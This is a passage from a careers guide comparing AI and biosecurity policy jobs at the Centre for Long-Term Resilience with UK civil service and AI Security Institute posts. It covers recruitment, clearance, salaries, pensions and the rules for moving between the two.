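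According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, about 90% of fellows say they would very likely recommend the fellowship and that it did much more for their long-term career than the alternative would have. This is encouraging, but fellows are guessing at what they would otherwise have done, and people who win places in such a competitive selection tend to do well anyway. GovAI lists governments, AI companies and think tanks among its alumni's employers but does not give numbers for each.

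### CLTR's own fellowship

CLTR is setting up its own biosecurity fellowship. Its July 2026 job advert, *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager*, offered a 12-month contract at £70,000 to £75,000 to run the pilot. The manager would design the programme, recruit and support the fellows, and evaluate the results. Funders had already approved an initial plan.

CLTR expected to finish interviews in September, so the manager has probably not been in post for long. CLTR has not said how many fellows there will be, what they will earn or how long they will stay. It is also unclear whether they will work at CLTR or inside government, because the stated aim of building up biosecurity expertise "in the UK system" could mean either.

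There is no sign of an equivalent for AI. One member of staff used to have the title "Senior AI–Biosecurity Fellow", but that was a job title rather than a place on a fellowship scheme. An AI version would be an obvious next step if the pilot goes well, but it is too uncertain to plan a career around yet.

### Where staff came from

Two people who have led CLTR's AI policy work had government experience. One of them, Tommy Shaffer Shane, led a £10 million programme at DSIT to analyse disinformation with AI, according to a profile by CNAS, an American think tank. Shaffer Shane's doctoral research at King's College London was on monitoring AI incidents, which became one of CLTR's main causes. CLTR listed Shaffer Shane as an AI Policy Manager in 2024 and as director of AI policy by September 2025. Such quick promotion is easier in a small, growing organisation.

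Hamish Hobbs advised the Australian prime minister and Britain's Office for AI, then researched long-term risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Longview's page on him describes a later job at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where he helped governments manage extreme risks. GovAI's page lists his current job as director of AI policy at CLTR.

Others came from universities. Jess Whittlestone held senior research posts at Cambridge before becoming head of AI policy (GovAI, *Jess Whittlestone*). Richard Moulange was doing a Cambridge PhD in machine learning for biomedicine and had completed a GovAI summer research fellowship (Federation of American Scientists, *Richard Moulange*). He held the "Fellow" title mentioned above and later became AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager, his job when 80,000 Hours interviewed him.

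Ben Robinson took a more ordinary route to becoming an AI Policy Manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CLTR's page *Ben Robinson* lists four years at the consultancy Deloitte, most recently on trustworthy AI, and earlier research at an ethics think tank in Sydney. This background suggests that a candidate does not need a doctorate or a government job first.

Five careers are far too few to show what CLTR prefers, and they don't include anyone it turned down. Some of these people also joined when CLTR was much smaller and may have recruited through personal contacts. None of the profiles mentions a CLTR contract or GovAI's applied track, but short biographies often omit minor jobs, so this is only weak evidence against either route.

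Much less is known about where people go after CLTR. The clearest case is Jade Leung's move to AISI, but she was a company director, which is a different position from a policy manager's. Someone who sees CLTR as a step towards a government job could ask at interview where the last few people to leave the AI team went.

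## How CLTR jobs compare with government posts

Someone who wants to work on AI policy in government can apply for a policy job in a department, apply to AISI, or join part-time through the DSIT Fellowship while keeping their current employer. DSIT ran all three until July 2026, when Andy Burnham broke up the department. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce there now directs the strategy and reports to the AI minister and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

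Recruiters were still using the old name, DSIT, two months later. The *AI Industry Opportunities Advisor*, a junior post from September 2026, offered DSIT's salary and terms. Applicants should ask which department will employ them, because pay can differ between departments.

### How government recruits

The civil service sets pay by grade. Graduates on its training schemes join at about the level of Higher Executive Officer. DSIT's *AI Adoption & Preparedness Analyst* (2026), a post at that grade, paid £36,735 to £39,670 outside London and £39,850 to £43,020 in London. The next grades up are Senior Executive Officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6. People at Grade 7 often lead a policy area or a small team. Above Grade 6 is the senior civil service, which starts with deputy directors. DSIT's *Deputy Director Research Unit Artificial Intelligence*, a post at AISI, offered £81,000.

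Requirements for policy jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI) vary a good deal. The *Strategy Lead* post, advertised in March 2026, was for a "seasoned Whitehall operator" who had already advised ministers or senior officials. The *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* post, advertised a month earlier at £40,415 to £48,620, listed government experience as desirable but required a deep understanding of how advanced AI could threaten national security.

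Candidates for the Strategy Lead job sent a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. The selection then had three stages:

1. A screening call of about 20 minutes.
2. An interview of up to an hour, for which candidates prepared a two-page briefing for a minister. AISI encouraged them to use AI for it, and planned to ask which model they had used and what prompts they had written.
3. An informal conversation with AISI's leaders.

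The second interview also covered "behaviours", the civil service's term for general skills such as making decisions and communicating. AISI says on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that it does not require answers in a rigid format, but the instructions in the Strategy Lead advertisement were to describe the situation, task, action and result. It is safer to prepare examples in that form.

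Nationality rules exclude some people from government posts. Most policy posts are open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and many Europeans with settled or pre-settled status. DSIT would not sponsor visas for the AISI policy posts described here. But AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for its technical jobs and sponsor their visas.

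Many government posts also require security clearance. The middle level, Security Check (SC), usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting (DV), for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten or more. The AI Security Institute's AI Risk Analysis Lead needed DV, while the Strategy Lead needed only SC. Someone who moved to the UK three years ago could therefore be eligible for the Strategy Lead post but probably not the other.

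The DSIT Fellowship is a 12-month part-time secondment, mainly for mid- to late-career experts. DSIT required applicants to be on an employer's payroll and to have a direct link, such as an award or fellowship, with one of nine partner bodies, including the Royal Society, the British Academy and the British Computer Society. Applicants needed the right to work in the UK but not British citizenship. The application was a statement of up to 300 words, followed by a conversation with the host team. DSIT reimburses the employer for the fellow's time, up to the equivalent civil service pay.

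Applications for the fourth cohort closed on 6 May 2026, with placements due to start that autumn. It is unclear whether there will be a fifth now that DSIT has been broken up. A CLTR employee with the right affiliation seems to meet the published conditions, and could get experience of government without resigning.

### What the work allows

Officials write the advice that ministers act on, and sometimes the policy text too. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, recalls having to help word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit, in his first few days. CLTR's staff can also propose wording, but an official decides whether to use it.

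Ministers still have the final say. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in its civil service guide, *Policy-oriented government jobs*, that officials have most influence where a minister has a vague goal or no time to manage the details. It interviewed a Treasury official who in effect decided how £250 million was spent, because ministers were looking only at larger sums. Many other civil servants told the charity that they did not feel influential.

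Officials with clearance can read intelligence that CLTR staff cannot, and AISI's researchers can test some models before release. This access makes their advice better informed, but they cannot take the information with them when they leave. CLTR's researchers have to work mostly from public evidence, so they can publish their reasoning for others to check.

CLTR offers more control over what you work on, at least if you already care about extreme risks. Its policy managers scope their own projects within their unit's priorities. Government AI work is much broader. Of the eight AI placements in the 2026 DSIT Fellowship, two were on copyright and others were on jobs, computing power and scientific research. Only the Frontier AI Fellow role, at the Government Office for Science, explicitly included preparing for AI risks. Someone who joins the civil service to work on loss of control over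 AI may first spend a year helping AI companies grow, though civil servants can move to another subject.

The freedom to criticise is probably the clearest advantage of a think tank. CLTR took its 2025 warning about emergency powers to TIME. An AISI official could put the same argument to a minister, but could hardly take it to a journalist. AISI lets its researchers publish and work with outsiders, so they keep more of this freedom than officials on an ordinary policy team. DSIT fellows on placement must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires impartiality.

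People's views of how fast government moves depend on where they worked before. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, a former fellow who moved from DSIT's AI risk team to AISI, found government fast compared with academia. Several of the civil servants 80,000 Hours interviewed called the culture stifling and bureaucratic. Irving thinks AISI now faces less friction because its good results earned it more freedom. A small think tank can start a project without asking another department, but may then wait years for anyone to act on the findings.

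Formal training is similar. AISI gives staff five days a year for learning, and CLTR allows up to five paid days on top of its training budget. Government offers more chances to manage people, since it has far more teams. The AI Risk Analysis Lead, for example, would have run a team of up to three analysts and written a quarterly report on AI risks. At CLTR, a policy manager works closely with the head of a small unit, which may mean more attention from a senior person.

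CLTR and the civil service offer different kinds of job security. CLTR depends on grants, the largest of which may end in August 2027. Permanent civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, but their work can change suddenly. Burnham replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers in July, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that AISI had a new director, Henry de Zoete, by August.

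DSIT lasted a little over three years. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that breaking it up will mean lost time and expertise, and uncertainty for civil servants. But the move to the Cabinet Office could help AISI, because it is now closer to the Prime Minister. Anyone considering a government post should probably expect the salary to be secure but the projects much less so.

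### A pay comparison

The fairest recent comparison is between CLTR's biosecurity policy manager post, advertised in January 2026, and the Incubator for AI's *G7- Senior Strategy Manager*, a Grade 7 policy job in London advertised in June. The Incubator is a government unit that builds AI tools for public services. Both figures are for someone starting at the bottom of the range.

| | CLTR policy manager | Grade 7 in London |
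|---|---|---|
| Salary | £70,000 | £61,620 |
| Employer pension contribution | £4,900 (7%) | £17,851 (28.97%) |
| Total | £74,900 | £79,471 |

CLTR pays £8,380 more in salary, but the government package is worth £4,571 more once the pension is included. CLTR would have to pay a salary of about £74,270 (£79,471 ÷ 1.07) to match it, which is well within CLTR's range.

Adding CLTR's £5,000 wellbeing budget reverses the result, bringing its total to £79,900, which is £429 more than the government total. Without that budget, CLTR's total of £74,900 is almost equal to that of AISI's AI Risk Analysis Lead, which started at £58,040 plus a pension contribution of £16,814, or £74,854 in all.

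The pensions also work differently. The civil service scheme pays a retirement income based on salary and length of service, so the employer's contribution is only a rough guide to what the pension is worth to one person. CLTR contributes up to 7%, and staff have to contribute themselves to get the full amount. Someone with rent to pay now may reasonably prefer the higher salary.

CLTR has no equivalent of civil service grades, so its jobs don't match government posts exactly. Its advertisement gave a single salary range, up to £90,000, for managers and senior managers, and it sets pay by skill and experience. The civil service usually starts outsiders at the bottom of the pay band, and it might hire the same person at a lower grade. DSIT's *AI Industry Opportunities Senior Advisor*, probably a Senior Executive Officer post, offered £44,620 plus a £12,926 pension contribution, or £57,546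 in total. CLTR offers £17,354 more than that. It therefore makes sense for a candidate to find out which grade they could realistically get before considering pensions.

### Where to start

The best reason to start in government is that officials learn how a proposal becomes a decision. They see which lawyers object, what the Treasury will pay for and how much a minister will read. That knowledge is useful at a think tank later, and 80,000 Hours considers the civil service good preparation for one. Government surely has more jobs, too. In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed ten roles on its UK Government page and none on its CLTR page, though the board is incomplete for both employers and so is a poor measure of the exact gap.

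Civil servants have to carry out decisions they disagree with, which is a serious drawback of government posts. Someone who thinks ministers are badly underestimating AI could spend years implementing a policy they consider reckless. 80,000 Hours replies that most officials manage this without much trouble, and that an official who dislikes a policy can try to make it less bad. This is reasonable for ordinary disagreements, but less reassuring to someone who thinks the policy risks a catastrophe.

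CLTR is attractive because policy researchers can specialise in extreme risks from the first day and say what they think. They also meet senior people early, because their job includes arranging and leading meetings with officials. A junior civil servant might write the briefing for such a meeting without attending it.

The main objection to working at CLTR instead of in government is that its staff can only persuade policymakers. A researcher who has never worked in government may recommend a sensible policy that fails for a reason an official would have spotted. Colleagues with government experience, such as Hamish Hobbs and Tommy Shaffer Shane, can catch some of these mistakes, but learning from them is slower than seeing a proposal fail firsthand.

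A 2017 guide from 80,000 Hours suggests think tanks for people who want to spend most of their time on research, and the civil service for all-rounders with better social skills. This advice only partly fits CLTR, which wants those social skills too. Because of its age, the guide is more useful on culture than on salaries.

Nobody who has worked both at CLTR and in government seems to have published a comparison of the two. Irving comes closest to comparing government with independent work. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed that most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". He still thinks governments have a critical role, but is leaving AISI, for family reasons, to start a non-profit research organisation. His experience suggests both settings are valuable, but he was a senior scientist with unusual access to decision makers,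 which a new policy manager would not have.

### Moving between the two

Moving from CLTR into government mostly requires winning an open competition and passing the checks. Officials moving the other way are also subject to the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which restrict lobbying and aim to stop officials from favouring a future employer while still in post. The rules normally apply for one year after an official leaves, or two years for members of the senior civil service.

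Officials below the most senior grades have to apply for permission only if their new job meets one of seven conditions. Two are especially relevant to CLTR. One is that the official has had any official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years, which could be as little as a meeting about incident reporting. The other is that the new job involves lobbying government or making representations to it. A CLTR policy manager's job includes government engagement, so an official taking that job should expect to apply.

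The department decides whether to approve the move, and it can delay it or attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying. Under such a ban, according to UK government guidance, former officials cannot ask for meetings on their employer's behalf, ask government for a decision or promote the employer's position uninvited. They can publish research, respond to formal consultations and accept an invitation to a roundtable. A new CLTR employee could therefore write reports for the first year while colleagues arrange the meetings. The guidance also discourages in-house lobbying jobs unless the employer keeps the person's work separate, so it makes sense to agree the duties with CLTR before applying for approval.

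Officials need approval before they accept or announce a job outside government. Returning to a former career counts in an applicant's favour, which helps someone who leaves a think tank for government and later goes back. Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), so two people with similar jobs may get different answers. The rules could change, since the Civil Service Commission (2026) opened a consultation on the process in June.

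### Three hypothetical readers

Reader A is British and a recent graduate, with a politics degree and a dissertation on AI regulation. The most realistic start is a junior policy post such as DSIT's *Policy Advisor AI and Society*, which offered £36,735 in June 2026. For the AI Industry Opportunities Advisor job, knowledge of AI was desirable but not essential. AISI's Transformative AI Engagement Officer job would be hard to get unless A knows the technology well. A CLTR policy job is unlikely without a record of independent work, and the DSIT Fellowship is for people much further into their careers.

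Jobs outside AI are also worth considering for A. *FAQ UK civil service job applications*, a collection of advice on the EA Forum, suggests starting in a less competitive policy area and moving after a few years. The Cabinet Office is one option for someone interested in emergencies. One job there involved training people for national crises and was open to people with a background in project delivery, policy or training (Government Recruitment Service, *UKRA Sponsor and Policy Advisor*, 2026). It paid £47,670 to £51,690, so A might need some work experience first.

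Reader B is a Brazilian governance postdoc who has worked at a British university for three years and needs a visa. Most civil service policy posts are closed to B, because Brazil is not in the Commonwealth and B has no settled status. CLTR is a realistic target if it will sponsor the post, and B's published research would help. An AISI technical job is possible only if B can also do technical work such as building evaluations. B could have applied for the DSIT Fellowship with an award from a body such as the British Academy, but would have competed with more senior people. If the scheme returns, it could give B time inside government without changing employer.

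Reader C is a Grade 7 official in the Home Office with SC clearance and eight years' experience. C could work at AISI temporarily on loan if the Home Office agreed. DSIT's *Head AISI Insights* post, at £71,525, would be a promotion, but C would struggle to get it now because applicants were asked to have DV clearance already. CLTR would probably value C's knowledge of Whitehall and might offer a higher salary. Before accepting an offer, C should ask the Home Office whether the business appointment rules would prevent the meetings with officials that CLTR wants C to lead.
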